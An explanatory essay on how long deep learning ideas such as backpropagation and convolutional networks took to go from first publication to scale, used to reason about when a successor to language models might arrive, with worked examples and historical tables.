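# How long deep learning ideas took to reach scale, and what that says about a successor to language models

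## The forecasting argument and its terms

The best-known AI systems of 2026 are language models, programs that learn to write by predicting human text. Many researchers expect further work on them to lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across nearly all intellectual work, though definitions vary. Others expect language models to fall short and think a successor paradigm, some other way of building AI, will have to replace them as the main route to greater capability. If they are right, how many years will pass after someone has the key idea for the successor before it works at full scale?

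Forecasters usually approach this question by looking at past ideas. Several of the ideas behind present-day AI were in the research literature for years, and a few for decades, before they took over their fields. The idea-to-scale lag is the number of years from a start date, such as first publication or first working demonstration, to an end date, such as a decisive benchmark win or dominant use (the point at which most leading systems for a task use the idea). With enough of these lags, a forecaster can try to estimate the next one.

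### Networks, training and chips

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Its input, such as pixels or pieces of words, is represented as numbers. The units in each layer multiply the numbers they receive by weights, add up the products, apply a simple rule to the sum and pass the result to the next layer. The last layer gives the answer, such as that a picture contains a cat. Deep learning is the use of networks with many layers.

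A new network starts with random weights, so its answers are worthless. Training changes the weights. In the most common form, a program shows the network an example, compares the network's answer with the right one and expresses the error as a single number, E. For each weight w it then works out how E would change if w rose slightly, and moves w a small step in the direction that lowers the error:

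new w = old w − η × ∂E/∂w

Here ∂E/∂w is the rate at which the error changes with that weight, and η sets the size of the step. After millions or billions of these steps, the answers become good. Backpropagation efficiently finds ∂E/∂w for every weight at once by working backwards from the output layer to the input.

Training a neural network consists almost entirely of multiplication and addition. A graphics processing unit (GPU), a chip first designed to draw video-game images, does thousands of these operations at once, while an ordinary processor does a handful. Researchers measure a training run by the number of arithmetic operations (FLOPs) it uses. Training GPT-4, the language model that OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOPs, according to a figure from the research group Epoch that the AI safety researcher Byrnes (2025) cites in *Foom & Doom 1*. A method can therefore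 be easy to write down but need far more computation than the chips of its day can provide.

### Imitation and experience

A language model assigns probabilities to text. Lambert (2026) explains in *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* that developers cut text into tokens, which are words or chunks of words, and the model predicts the next token from the ones before it. Repeating this prediction produces a passage one token at a time. During the main phase of training, the right answer is whatever the human writer put next. This is imitation learning, in which the system improves by reproducing human output more closely.

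Reinforcement learning trains a program with rewards instead of model answers. The program must find out by trial which actions earn the most reward, according to *Experience beats knowledge* (NUS, 2025), a report of a lecture by Richard Sutton, one of the field's founders. Its training data are the results of its own actions, so it learns from experience. The standard example is Google DeepMind's AlphaZero, which started with no human games to copy. According to *The Era of Experience* (Silver, 2025), it learned through reinforcement learning to defeat champions at Go, chess and shogi.

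Imitation lets a system learn a great deal quickly, because people have already found things out and written them down. Byrnes argues that it also naturally limits the system to existing human knowledge. A system that learns from experience starts from nothing, which is slow and often fails, but nothing in the method limits it to the human level. Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, predict that a new generation of agents will gain superhuman abilities by learning predominantly from experience.

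Present-day language models already mix the two. RLHF Book's *Lecture 5* describes the mixture using the computer scientist Yann LeCun's 2016 cake analogy: learning from internet text is the bulk of the cake, training on examples of good answers is the icing, and reinforcement learning is the cherry. Reinforcement learning has since taken on a larger role. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) call it central to improving these models on complex reasoning tasks.

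How far this changes what a language model is remains in dispute. Byrnes (2026), defending *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL* against commenters, holds that an hour of GPU time conveys orders of magnitude less information through reinforcement learning than through imitation. One commenter replied that bits of information differ in value: a few of them may govern how the model reasons, while most record facts about pastries. Another asked why companies would spend a fifth or more of their training compute on so inefficient a method. (The one-fifth figure is itself a guess, as Byrnes and the commenters acknowledge.)

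An example from the same exchange shows that the disagreement is smaller than it looks. Suppose a problem needs 20 correct steps in a row, and a model gets each step right 10 per cent of the time. If the steps are independent, its chance of solving the problem is 0.1²⁰, which is effectively zero. If reinforcement learning raises the rate per step to 95 per cent, the chance becomes 0.95²⁰, or about 36 per cent. The model is now useful, although it could already produce every step some of the time. Byrnes takes this as a reason to doubt that the model has found anything new, but that may not matter to a company that sells it.

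The dispute affects estimates of when a successor will arrive. If the successor is reinforcement learning on a much larger scale, its key idea has been published and the lag has already begun, but if it is a learning algorithm that nobody has thought of yet, as Byrnes expects, the lag has not started.

Sutton and LeCun both think that language models alone will not be enough. In Sequoia Capital's 2026 podcast *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Sutton objects that a language model's weights stop changing once training ends and that the internet is finite. LeCun objects that present systems cannot predict the consequences of their actions, according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026). Each has a company building an alternative. By contrast, Astral Codex Ten's blog post *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026) points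 out that language models still improve with scale, and that the leading laboratories don't need a new paradigm as long as this continues.

### Forecasting from similar cases

The question about lags is conditional, so a forecaster can work on it without settling that dispute. The usual method is reference class forecasting, which is based on a theory by psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. They found that people planning a project tend to think about its particular parts and steps, the "inside view", and so underestimate how long it will take and how much it will cost. The remedy is to start from the "outside view", the results of similar projects.

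In practice this takes three steps. A city that wants to know when its new metro line will open first picks a reference class, a set of past cases such as metro lines in comparable cities. It then sets out the full spread of their outcomes, including how many opened on time, two years late or ten years late. Last, it places its own project within that spread and adjusts the estimate if it has good evidence that its line is easier or harder than most. Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to project management*, traces the practical method to a study of the inaccuracy of demand forecasts for public works, and records that the American Planning Association endorsed it in 2005.

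The known weakness is the choice of reference class. Someone who wants the chance that a particular aircraft will crash can count crashes among all aircraft, among aircraft of that make, or among that airline's flights in the past ten years. All three counts are correct, but they give different answers. *Multitudinous outside views* concludes that a forecaster must already have an idea of which cases are similar before counting them, and that this idea is itself an inside-view judgement.

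Conversable Economist's *Reference Class Forecasting* (2023) reproduces Kahneman's advice on choosing a reference class. Asked whether the right class for a new film is the director's earlier films or other films of the same genre, he said there is no single answer and guessed that Flyvbjerg would recommend using more than one class. If the classes agree, the forecast is probably about right, but if they disagree, "you need to do some more thinking."

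*Taboo "Outside View"*, an essay on how forecasters misuse the term, notes that people often say they are doing reference class forecasting when they are only reasoning by analogy, and that a proper reference class needs a larger sample and an especially tight analogy. Metro lines can meet that standard, but few deep learning ideas have gone on to dominate a field, and those few differ a good deal from one another. A forecast based on their lags is closer to analogy than the term "reference class" suggests, and it should have wide error bars from the start.

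### Three intervals

Past lags cover only part of the distance to AGI. If AGI needs a successor, the total time T is a sum:

T = D + L + S

D is discovery time, the years from now until someone publishes the successor's key idea, and it is zero if someone already has. L is the idea-to-scale lag. S is the time from scale to AGI. It is a separate term because a method can dominate its field and still be far from general intelligence, as convolutional networks for image recognition were in the 2010s.

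The historical record bears directly only on L. A date for AGI also depends on D and S, which is easy to forget when a forecast begins with a list of past lags. If D is four years and S is two, both invented for illustration, a lag of three years puts AGI nine years away and a lag of 26 years puts it 32 years away. Past lags don't show whether those values of D and S are sensible. A forecaster needs another method to estimate D. Astral Codex Ten, for instance, reasons from the age of the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. The transformer is nine years old, so the next idea of that size may be about nine years off.

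The same post treats L as a separate quantity and predicts that it will be short. Five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, but most of that time went into scaling up, and the large data centres now exist. Any leading laboratory willing to commit to a new idea could give it enormous computing power almost at once. Spare compute built for one method can be used for another, which is a reason to adjust the historical lags downwards. The size of the adjustment should depend on how much of the old lags was spent waiting for hardware.

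Byrnes has a more radical view, which challenges the division itself. He expects most of the work on a successor to happen while it still looks irrelevant. After that, he thinks, the step to superintelligence (AI that figures things out much better and faster than people in essentially every domain) would take between zero and two years. He argues that language models became useful early because they could copy human text. A system that learns from scratch gets no such help, so whatever allows it to reach human-level understanding should also take it beyond that level with little extra effort. If that is correct, S is close to zero, and L might have no visible end before AGI arrives, because the successor would go from niche research to general intelligence without a period of dominant use.

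A long reply beneath the post disputes this. The commenter argues that weaker versions of the new method would come first, and that developers would combine them with language models or with imitation to get earlier returns. The commenter also notes that chess and Go programs took many years to pass through the human range. This last point has some force because Byrnes relies on the analogy to board games. It also suggests that L and S can be distinguished for most plausible successors, although the boundary may be blurred.

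### The five usual cases

Discussions of these lags often refer to five ideas. One is backpropagation, which appeared above. Convolutional networks detect small patterns in an image, using the same weights at every position. Long short-term memory networks (LSTMs) process a sequence step by step and carry a memory from one step to the next. Deep Q-learning is a form of reinforcement learning in which a neural network estimates the future reward of each possible action. Transformers let each token in a passage draw directly on other tokens, however far away.

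| Idea | Start date | End date | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 1986: paper on training multi-layer networks | 2012: AlexNet wins the ImageNet image-recognition contest | 26 years |
| Convolutional networks | 1989: network that reads handwritten digits | 2012: AlexNet wins the ImageNet contest | 23 years |
| LSTMs | 1997: first journal paper | 2016: Google adopts them for translation | 19 years |
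| Deep Q-learning | 2013: program that plays Atari video games | 2016: AlphaGo beats a Go champion | 3 years |
| Transformers | 2017: first paper | 2020: OpenAI's language model GPT-3 | 3 years |

The dates in every row are provisional and open to dispute. Backpropagation had earlier inventors. AlphaGo used reinforcement learning and deep networks but was not a deep Q-learning system, so its row may combine two different ideas. Even the transformer, the most recent and best-documented case, has no agreed lag. It is three years if the end date is GPT-3 and five if it is ChatGPT in 2022.

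The lags also fall into two widely separated groups, with three of 19 to 26 years and two of three years. Neither the mean of 14.8 years nor the median of 19 therefore describes a typical case. The five lags are not independent either, since AlexNet's win in 2012 ended both of the longest ones. A forecaster who drops the backpropagation row for that reason gets a median of 11 years, which is eight years from the nearest lag in the table.

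## When an idea begins and when it has scaled: the case of backpropagation

Backpropagation has the longest lag of the five usual cases, 26 years, and the least settled. Writers on its history place the method's start anywhere between the early 1960s and 1986. The lag could end with a product that banks installed in the 1990s or with a contest in 2012. Some of the disagreement arises because writers define the method differently, so a small example will help first.

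### A worked example

An example network has one input, two units in a middle or "hidden" layer, and one output unit. The input x is 2 and the right answer is 3. Weights a₁ = 0.5 and a₂ = 1 connect the input to the hidden units, and weights b₁ = 2 and b₂ = −0.5 connect the hidden units to the output. Each hidden unit passes on a positive sum unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero.

The forward pass runs the network from input to output:

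h₁ = 0.5 × 2 = 1

h₂ = 1 × 2 = 2

y = 2 × 1 + (−0.5) × 2 = 1

The answer is 1 and should be 3. If the error is E = ½(y − 3)², then E = 2.

The backward pass starts at the output. The slope of E with respect to y is y − 3 = −2, so a tiny increase in y lowers the error by about twice as much. Since b₁ multiplies h₁, the slope for b₁ is −2 × 1 = −2. For b₂ it is −2 × 2 = −4.

The weights of the first layer affect the error only indirectly. Changing a₁ changes h₁, which changes y, which changes E. By the chain rule of calculus, the rate at which E changes with a₁ is the product of the rates for these three steps.

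∂E/∂a₁ = ∂E/∂y × ∂y/∂h₁ × ∂h₁/∂a₁ = −2 × 2 × 2 = −8

∂E/∂a₂ = ∂E/∂y × ∂y/∂h₂ × ∂h₂/∂a₂ = −2 × (−0.5) × 2 = 2

Each weight then moves against its slope. With a step size η of 0.05, the update is:

| Weight | Old value | Slope | New value |
|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 0.5 | −8 | 0.9 |
| a₂ | 1 | 2 | 0.9 |
| b₁ | 2 | −2 | 2.1 |
| b₂ | −0.5 | −4 | −0.3 |

With the new weights the network's answer is 3.24, and the error falls from 2 to about 0.03. Real training is far slower because one set of weights has to suit many examples.

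The same slope of −2 at the output was used for all four weights, and this reuse makes the method efficient. The obvious alternative is to nudge one weight, run the network again and see how the error changes. That takes an extra run for every weight, so a network with a million weights would need a million extra runs for one update. Griewank (2012), in *Who Invented the Reverse Mode of Differentiation?*, quotes a 1982 remark by the optimisation researcher Phil Wolfe that computing a function and all its slopes together usually takes only 1.5 times as much computation as the function alone. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, once experimented with a machine that nudged its settings one at a time. It failed to learn, and according to the essay *backstory of backpropagation*, which draws on interviews with the researchers involved, the failure helped to put him off neural networks.

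Backpropagation also needs units whose output has a useful slope. Most early networks used units that output either 0 or 1, because the standard model of a neuron either fired or didn't. A small change in a weight usually doesn't change such a unit's output, so the slope is zero and there is no error signal to send backwards. Bernard Widrow, who spent years trying to train two layers at once, later said that he and his colleagues had badly wanted something like backpropagation.

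### Who published it, and when

Control engineers were the first to come close to backpropagation. They worked backwards from the end of a process to calculate how a small change of control at one stage would alter the final result. *Annotated History of Modern AI and Deep Learning* (Schmidhuber, 2022) lists a 1960 paper by Henry Kelley as a precursor. It doesn't count Kelley's paper as the invention, because the methods of the 1960s handled only links from one stage to the next and didn't exploit the sparse connections of large networks. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020), an essay on how the available chips decide which ideas succeed, is less strict and dates the invention to 1963.

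Seppo Linnainmaa, a student in Helsinki, set out the general method in his 1970 master's thesis on rounding error. A computer rounds off at every step of a long calculation, and he wanted to know how much each small error affects the result. This is the same problem as finding how much each weight affects E. Griewank reports that Linnainmaa had the idea one afternoon in a Copenhagen park. The thesis was in Finnish, and he published some of its results in English only in 1976. He didn't promote the method as an efficient way to find slopes, and it got little response until Griewank telephoned him in the late 1980s. By then people in chemical engineering, circuit design and compiler writing had found versions of it, and Griewank had rediscovered it himself.

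In the historical note *Who invented backpropagation?*, Schmidhuber credits Linnainmaa as the first to publish the method but acknowledges that Linnainmaa's thesis did not mention neural networks. Paul Werbos, a doctoral student at Harvard, worked out the method around 1971 with neural networks in mind. His committee rejected it as a thesis subject, so he used it to fit a statistical model of nationalism and political assimilation, for which the usual technique was too slow. He received his doctorate in 1974. His thesis has only a preliminary discussion of neural networks, and he published a proper proposal for training them in 1982.

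That same year the psychologist David Rumelhart rediscovered the method without knowing about Werbos. In *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986) showed that hidden units could learn to represent useful features of a task without anyone designing those features by hand. By Schmidhuber's estimate, computing had become about 1,000 times cheaper since 1970, which made such experiments much easier to run. According to the survey *Automatic Differentiation* (2015), the method became popular mainly through Rumelhart's work.

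The paper's four references include neither Linnainmaa nor Werbos. Schmidhuber objects that several researchers who republished the method in the 1980s left out the earlier work, even in their later surveys. He objected again when Geoffrey Hinton received the 2019 Honda Prize, because he read the prize citation as crediting Hinton with the invention. In a reply included in Synced's *Who Invented Backpropagation?* (2020), Hinton wrote that he had never claimed to have invented backpropagation. He said that Rumelhart had invented it independently, long after people in other fields, and that the three of them hadn't known the history when they first published. Hinton did claim that he had clearly demonstrated the method could learn interesting internal representations, "and that this is what made it popular."

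Rumelhart had similarly said in a 1995 interview that others had discovered the method earlier, but that none of them had really done anything with it. This is unfair to Werbos, who had applied it to a real problem and spent years trying to interest other people in it.

Schmidhuber and Hinton largely agree about the order of events but disagree about credit, a dispute that a forecaster doesn't need to settle. *Backstory of backpropagation* distinguishes "priority", which means being first, from "paternity", which means being the source of later work. It gives Linnainmaa only priority, Rumelhart only paternity, and Werbos both. Paternity still matters for a forecast, because if nobody read Linnainmaa's 1970 thesis, almost no one was developing the idea in the years after it, and those years are weak evidence of how long development takes.

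### Kinds of start and end date

Four kinds of event can serve as a start date. First publication is the earliest paper that states the idea. The first working demonstration is the earliest use of it on a real task. Popularisation is when researchers in the field generally know about it. The fourth is the arrival of the last missing ingredient the idea needed to work at scale, such as a faster chip.

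For backpropagation these fall in 1970, 1974, 1986 and, on Hooker's account, the early 2000s, when researchers began to train neural networks on GPUs. Ordinary processors are poorly suited to a neural network's large multiplications because they have to move data to and from memory through a narrow channel. Hooker notes that in 2012 Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that could recognise cats, and a year later another team solved the same task with two processor cores and four GPUs. Schmidhuber dates the first neural network on a GPU to 2004, though it had few layers. The last ingredient may have arrived later still, since the large collection of labelled photographs that AlexNet learned from didn't exist in 2004.

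An end date can be a benchmark win, where the idea beats its rivals in a public test; dominant use, as defined earlier; or mass deployment, where many people or firms rely on a product that contains the idea. With backpropagation, mass deployment came before the decisive benchmark win. From 1996 banks in the United States used networks trained with it to read the amounts on cheques, but for more than a decade most leading computer vision systems relied on hand-designed features. The decisive win was AlexNet's in 2012, though Schmidhuber would put the end in 2010, when his own team trained a deep network with plain backpropagation on GPUs and set a record on a well-known test of handwritten digits. He concedes that his history gives his own group a prominent place.

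Dominant use is harder to date because the date depends on how broadly the field is defined. By mid-1987 backpropagation was the most popular way to train networks with several layers, but few people were training such networks. In image recognition it became dominant only after AlexNet.

The grid gives the lag in years from each start date to two of the possible end dates.

| Start date | Kind of start | To cheque reading, 1996 | To AlexNet, 2012 |
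|---|---|---|---|
| 1963: Hooker's date | First publication, loosely defined | 33 | 49 |
| 1970: Linnainmaa's thesis | First publication | 26 | 42 |
| 1974: Werbos's thesis | First working demonstration | 22 | 38 |
| 1982: Werbos's paper | First publication for neural networks | 14 | 30 |
| 1986: Rumelhart and colleagues | Popularisation | 10 | 26 |
| 2004: neural network on a GPU | Last missing ingredient | none | 8 |

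The lag for backpropagation ranges from eight to 49 years, depending on which events mark its start and end. Two pairs of events with nothing in common both give the familiar figure of 26 years. Writers can also date the same work differently. Hooker dates Linnainmaa's contribution to 1976, the year of his English article, and Rumelhart's to 1988, two years after the paper in *Nature*.

These numbers are all correct, but for different questions. Choosing a start date specifies what has already happened, and choosing an end date specifies what the forecaster is waiting for.

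| Counting from | To a benchmark win | To dominant use | To mass deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| First publication | How long can a sound idea go unproven? | How long before a new idea takes over its field? | How long before a new idea reaches the public? |
| First working demonstration | How long from a prototype to beating the best rival? | How long from a prototype to the standard method? | How long from a prototype to a widely used product? |
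| Popularisation | Once a field knows of an idea, how long until it wins? | Once a field knows of an idea, how long until researchers drop the alternatives? | Once a field knows of an idea, how long until customers rely on it? |
| Last missing ingredient | How fast can an idea win when nothing holds it back? | How fast can a field switch methods? | How fast can industry roll out a method that is ready? |

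The usual list of five cases counts backpropagation from its popularisation but transformers from their first publication. If backpropagation were also counted from first publication, its lag would be 42 years, and the gap between the old cases and the recent ones would be even wider.

The start date also has to fit the rest of the forecast. In the sum T = D + L + S, discovery time D ends when someone publishes the successor's key idea, so the lag L has to begin there. The 26-year figure for L counts from popularisation, so a forecaster who uses it must extend D until the successor's key idea is popularised. For backpropagation, publication and popularisation were 16 years apart, and a forecast that overlooks the difference leaves out those 16 years.

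### First and final obscure papers

In October 2025 Byrnes divided the time differently, in reply to a sceptic who thought it extremely unlikely that a new paradigm could go from conception to AGI within seven years. The sceptic had cited backpropagation as one precedent, counting 41 years from 1970 to AlexNet (which the sceptic dated to 2011). Byrnes distinguished the first obscure paper on an approach from the last one, after which the approach is impressive enough to stop being obscure. He agreed that getting from the first obscure paper to superintelligence takes far more than seven years, but disputed that it takes that long from the last one. He pointed out that many approaches have been in development for years or decades without attracting notice, and that the successor to language models could be one of them.

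If the successor's first paper has already been published, part of the lag may be over. Suppose that paper appeared in 2010 and the lag will be 26 years. In 2026, ten of those years remain, so a forecaster who counts all 26 years from 2026 will predict a date 16 years too late.

The final obscure paper on backpropagation is hard to identify even in hindsight. The method stopped being obscure among neural network researchers in 1986, so the final obscure paper would be one from shortly before, such as Werbos's 1982 paper or a 1985 paper by Yann LeCun that Rumelhart and colleagues cite. AlexNet came 27 to 30 years after those papers. Computer vision researchers, however, ignored networks trained with backpropagation for much longer. Schmidhuber says that his team's paper on DanNet, an image-recognition network that had been winning contests since 2011, reached them only in July 2012. Judged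 by when computer vision researchers took notice, the final obscure paper came out a few months before AlexNet's win.

The same history therefore supports Byrnes's claim or undermines it, depending on who has to be unaware of an idea for it to be obscure. His phrase "impressive enough" favours the later date. But this makes part of his claim true by definition, because a paper qualifies as the final obscure one only if impressive results follow it. The rest of the claim, that superintelligence would come within a few years of those results, could be false, but the history of backpropagation can't test it.

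The distinction would be more useful if someone could recognise the final obscure paper when it came out. The people best placed to do this for backpropagation mostly failed. Werbos's committee first doubted that the method would work, then told him it would work but was too trivial for a Harvard doctorate. Minsky declined to support him on the grounds that everybody knew neurons produce only ones and zeros. When Rumelhart explained the method to Hinton in 1982, Hinton told him it wouldn't work because it would get stuck at settings that no small step could improve, even though better ones existed. Rumelhart had slides on backpropagation ready for a meeting in 1983 but decided at the last minute to talk about something else. In 1991, five years after the paper in *Nature*, Minsky said that backpropagation was not a good discovery and couldn't learn anything difficult.

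People learned more from running the method than from reading about it. Terrence Sejnowski, who was working with Hinton on a rival technique, the Boltzmann machine, tried backpropagation after Rumelhart showed it to him in 1983 and soon found it about ten times faster. Hinton came back to it only after more than a year of trouble with Boltzmann machines. None of the ten students in his research group would volunteer to program it, so he wrote the program himself over a weekend. The hidden units didn't arrange themselves as he expected, and he thought the method was no good until he looked at the error and saw that it was zero.

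These recollections come from people who already knew how the story had turned out, and they concern an idea that succeeded. Harvard committees presumably called many bad ideas trivial too, so a forecaster who took every such rejection as a sign of promise would have a long list of papers and no way to choose among them. The case supports at most a weak rule: an experiment in which someone outside the original group gets a large gain over a method they already use is better evidence than expert opinion of the paper.

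Popularisation is the nearest event that people can observe as it happens, and backpropagation took 26 years to get from there to AlexNet's win, which was still far short of general intelligence. Byrnes could answer that the delay was a wait for chips, which now exist. Hooker supports the first point, since she attributes the gap largely to unsuitable hardware. Schmidhuber adds a second cause, which is that until 2010 many researchers were convinced that a network with many layers had to be trained separately on unlabelled data first, and that plain backpropagation would never be enough. The two causes are hard to separate because the experiment that proved those researchers wrong ran on GPUs.

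## Convolutional networks, from 1989 to AlexNet in 2012

Convolutional networks took 23 years to go from reading zip codes in 1989 to AlexNet's contest win in 2012. Neural network researchers already knew about backpropagation by 1989, so obscurity explains less of this lag than of the previous one. The 1989 network and AlexNet also have nearly the same design, so we can compare them number by number to see what changed.

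### How convolution works

A convolutional layer detects the same small pattern anywhere in an image. For example, a detector with two weights, −1 and +1, can scan a row of seven pixels, where 0 is black and 1 is white. It multiplies one pixel by −1 and its right-hand neighbour by +1, adds the results, then moves one pixel along and repeats.

| Row of pixels | Output at the six positions |
|---|---|
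| 0 0 1 1 1 0 0 | 0, 1, 0, 0, −1, 0 |
| 0 0 0 1 1 1 0 | 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, −1 |

The output is 1 where a white stroke begins and −1 where it ends. In the second row, the stroke is one pixel further right, so the output pattern also shifts right by one. All six output positions use the same two weights, which is called weight sharing. A layer with a separate weight for each pair of pixel and output would need 7 × 6 = 42 weights.

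The network learns the two weights through backpropagation, which adds up the slopes from all six positions before changing a shared weight. A stroke anywhere in the row therefore helps train the detector for every other position.

In *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network*, Le Cun, Boser and colleagues, the Bell Labs group that built the zip-code reader, used detectors that each cover a patch of five by five pixels. Each detector produces a map of 576 outputs that share 26 weights (25 for the patch and one constant). Without sharing, the map would need 14,976 weights. After each set of maps, a layer averages neighbouring outputs and halves the resolution, so that a slightly shifted or distorted digit gives almost the same result.

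LeCun and his colleagues argued that a fully connected network would have far too many weights to work on digits it had not seen in training. They therefore used as few adjustable weights as they could without making the network too weak for the task, and reached their design by pruning a network with four times as many. Keeping the network small was sensible with fewer than 10,000 training images, but what later worked was the same design with millions of weights.

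### From the neocognitron to AlexNet

Kunihiko Fukushima's neocognitron, published in 1980, already had the layout of a convolutional network, alternating layers of pattern detectors with layers that tolerate small shifts. He based it on what the physiologists David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel had found in the visual system of cats. His network formed its detectors without labelled examples, whereas the Bell Labs group used backpropagation. The lag from the neocognitron to AlexNet is 32 years. The usual start date of 1989 is still defensible, because AlexNet used both the layout and backpropagation, and Fukushima had only the layout.

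When Yann LeCun joined Bell Labs in October 1988, colleagues there had just built a zip-code reader whose first layers they had set by hand. *Backpropagation Applied to Handwritten Zip Code Recognition* (LeCun, Boser and colleagues, 1989) described a network that learned all its layers from digits on envelopes that had passed through the post office in Buffalo, New York. The network misread 5 per cent of the test digits. Two people who tried the same test misread 2.5 per cent on average.

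A product followed quickly. The network in the companion paper ran on a signal-processing chip inside a PC and read 10 to 12 digits a second from a camera. Banks' cheque-reading machines used a descendant of it with about 60,000 weights. By 2001 the machines were reading an estimated 20 million cheques a day, roughly a tenth of all cheques in the United States. LeCun (2006) reported an error rate of 0.8 per cent for a network of that size, trained on 60,000 handwritten digits.

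Convolutional networks did poorly when LeCun and others tried them on larger and more complex images, such as photographs, according to Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*. Much of the field moved to support vector machines, a mathematically tidier way of sorting examples into categories. The article's author took a computer science course at Princeton in 2008 and came away thinking that neural networks were a backwater.

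By then the hardware was changing. In 2006 Nvidia announced CUDA, software that let programmers use its GPUs for work other than graphics. That same year, Kumar Chellapilla and colleagues trained a convolutional network on a GPU four times faster than on an ordinary processor. In 2009 Rajat Raina and colleagues reported speedups of up to 70 times for a different kind of network, with 100 million weights. Dan Cireşan and others in Schmidhuber's team, who had set the 2010 digit record, got a 60-fold speedup for their convolutional network DanNet in 2011. DanNet won four image contests between May 2011 and September 2012.

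The labelled photographs came from Fei-Fei Li, who began work on ImageNet at Princeton in 2007. Her previous collection had 9,000 images in 101 categories, and ImageNet would have 14 million in nearly 22,000. According to Understanding AI, Li and a student expected selecting and labelling the images to take more than 18 years, even with dozens of undergraduates helping. Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, cut this to two years, with three people looking at each image. A mentor told her she had taken the idea "way too far", and when she presented ImageNet at a conference in 2009, it was only as a poster. She then turned part of it into an annual contest. Support vector machines won in 2010 and 2011, and the 2011 winner hardly improved on the 2010 result.

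Jitendra Malik, a computer vision researcher who was sceptical of neural networks, helped bring them into the ImageNet contest. He told Geoffrey Hinton that they would have to succeed on the photographs that computer vision researchers used. Hinton thought the first collection Malik suggested was too small, so Malik suggested ImageNet. Hinton's student Alex Krizhevsky trained the network, AlexNet, in his bedroom at his parents' house, on two GPUs of a model released at $500. AlexNet won the 2012 contest, beating the runner-up by more than ten percentage points.

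### The two networks side by side

| | Zip-code reader, 1989 | AlexNet, 2012 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 9,760 | 60 million | about 6,100 |
| Training images | 7,291 | 1.2 million | about 165 |
| Numbers per image | 256 | 150,528 | 588 |
| Passes through the images | 23 | 90 | about 4 |
| Operations in all forward passes | 2.2 × 10¹⁰ | 1.5 × 10¹⁷ | about 7 million |
| Hardware | one Sun-4/260 workstation | two Nvidia GTX 580 GPUs | |
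| Training time | 3 days | 5 to 6 days | about 1.8 |
| Test error | 5.0%, one guess among 10 digits | 15.3%, five guesses among 1,000 categories | not comparable |

The operations row is an estimate. The 1989 network had 64,660 connections, each requiring one multiplication and one addition per forward pass, and it processed 167,693 images in total during training. AlexNet takes about 1.43 billion operations per forward pass and processed about 108 million images. The backward passes multiply both totals by a similar factor, so the ratio stays about the same.

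The error rates are for different tasks. Random guessing would be wrong 90 per cent of the time on the digits and 99.5 per cent on the photographs. AlexNet's 15.3 per cent comes from averaging the predictions of seven networks, while the other rows each describe a single network. Two of the seven had first trained on a larger set of 15 million images.

Training AlexNet took about seven million times as much arithmetic as training LeCun's 1989 network, but Krizhevsky waited only about twice as long for his result. At the speed of the 1989 workstation, training AlexNet would have taken some 58,000 years. Ordinary processors were far faster by 2012, but according to Understanding AI, the two GPUs Krizhevsky used were hundreds of times faster than a processor of the time. At that ratio, training on an ordinary processor would have taken more than a year instead of less than a week.

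The table also shows that the number of weights per training image rose about 37-fold, from little more than one in the zip-code reader to 50 in AlexNet. By the 1989 design principle, AlexNet should have memorised its training set and failed on new pictures. It didn't, partly because it used training methods that LeCun's group lacked.

### Karpathy's re-run

In 2022 Andrej Karpathy, a former head of computer vision at Tesla, rebuilt the 1989 network to see how much those methods helped. The original digits seem to be lost, so he took the same number from a later collection and shrank them to the old size. Training took about 90 seconds on his laptop. The rebuilt network made 82 errors on 2,007 test digits, against 102 for the original. Chameleon's *Reproducing "Deep Neural Nets"* (2023) turns his blog post about the project into exercises for students.

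He then updated the training method step by step without changing the size of the network. In the table, each of the first five rows includes the changes from the rows above it. The last two rows show his results with 50,000 training images, about seven times as many as before.

| Version | Errors out of 2,007 | Compared with the rebuilt network |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt 1989 network | 82 | |
| Modern measure of error | 87 | 6% more |
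| Modern rule for adjusting weights (AdamW) | 72 | 12% fewer |
| Copies of images shifted by up to one pixel | 43 | 48% fewer |
| Dropout and rectified units | 32 | 61% fewer |
| 1989 methods, 50,000 images | 54 | 34% fewer |
| Modern methods, 50,000 images | 24 | 71% fewer |

Modern methods alone removed about 60 per cent of the errors, and more data alone removed about a third. The gains overlap, because once the modern methods were in place, the extra images removed only eight more errors. The small differences in the table could be due to chance. Karpathy also evaluated every change on the same test digits, which probably makes the later results look slightly better than they are.

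The modern methods nearly quadrupled the training time, so in 1989 a run would have taken almost 12 days instead of three. LeCun's group could have waited that long, but they didn't know which methods to try, and finding out was slow on their computer. At three days per run, a workstation could finish about 120 runs in a year, while Karpathy's laptop could do as many in three hours.

Handwritten digits are too easy to test what a larger network would gain, however, since even the rebuilt 1989 network gets 96 per cent of them right. Karpathy ran out of easy improvements and concluded that anyone sent back to 1989 with today's knowledge would soon need a bigger computer. Several important later inventions, such as connections that skip layers, help mainly in networks far larger than this one.

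### The hardware lottery

Hooker says an idea wins the "hardware lottery" when it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, whether or not it is better than its rivals. Her main example is deep neural networks, which lost this lottery for decades. Most of the algorithms they needed had been published by 1989, long before researchers had suitable chips.

Her essay also explains why nobody fixed this with a better chip. General-purpose processors were improving so predictably that they would soon catch up with any specialised design, so few companies risked building one. Most of the special machines of the 1980s suited the logic programs that dominated AI at the time. Some promising neural network chips appeared in the 1990s but had too few buyers to pay for further versions. Sales to video game players eventually paid for the development of graphics chips, which researchers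 then used for neural networks.

Software also held the field back. The favoured AI languages, LISP and Prolog, were awkward for neural networks, and good tools for them became common only in the 2000s. In *Deep Learning Hardware*, a talk to chip engineers, LeCun (2019) called the history of neural networks "inextricable from hardware". The weights of one early network, for example, were dials turned by motors.

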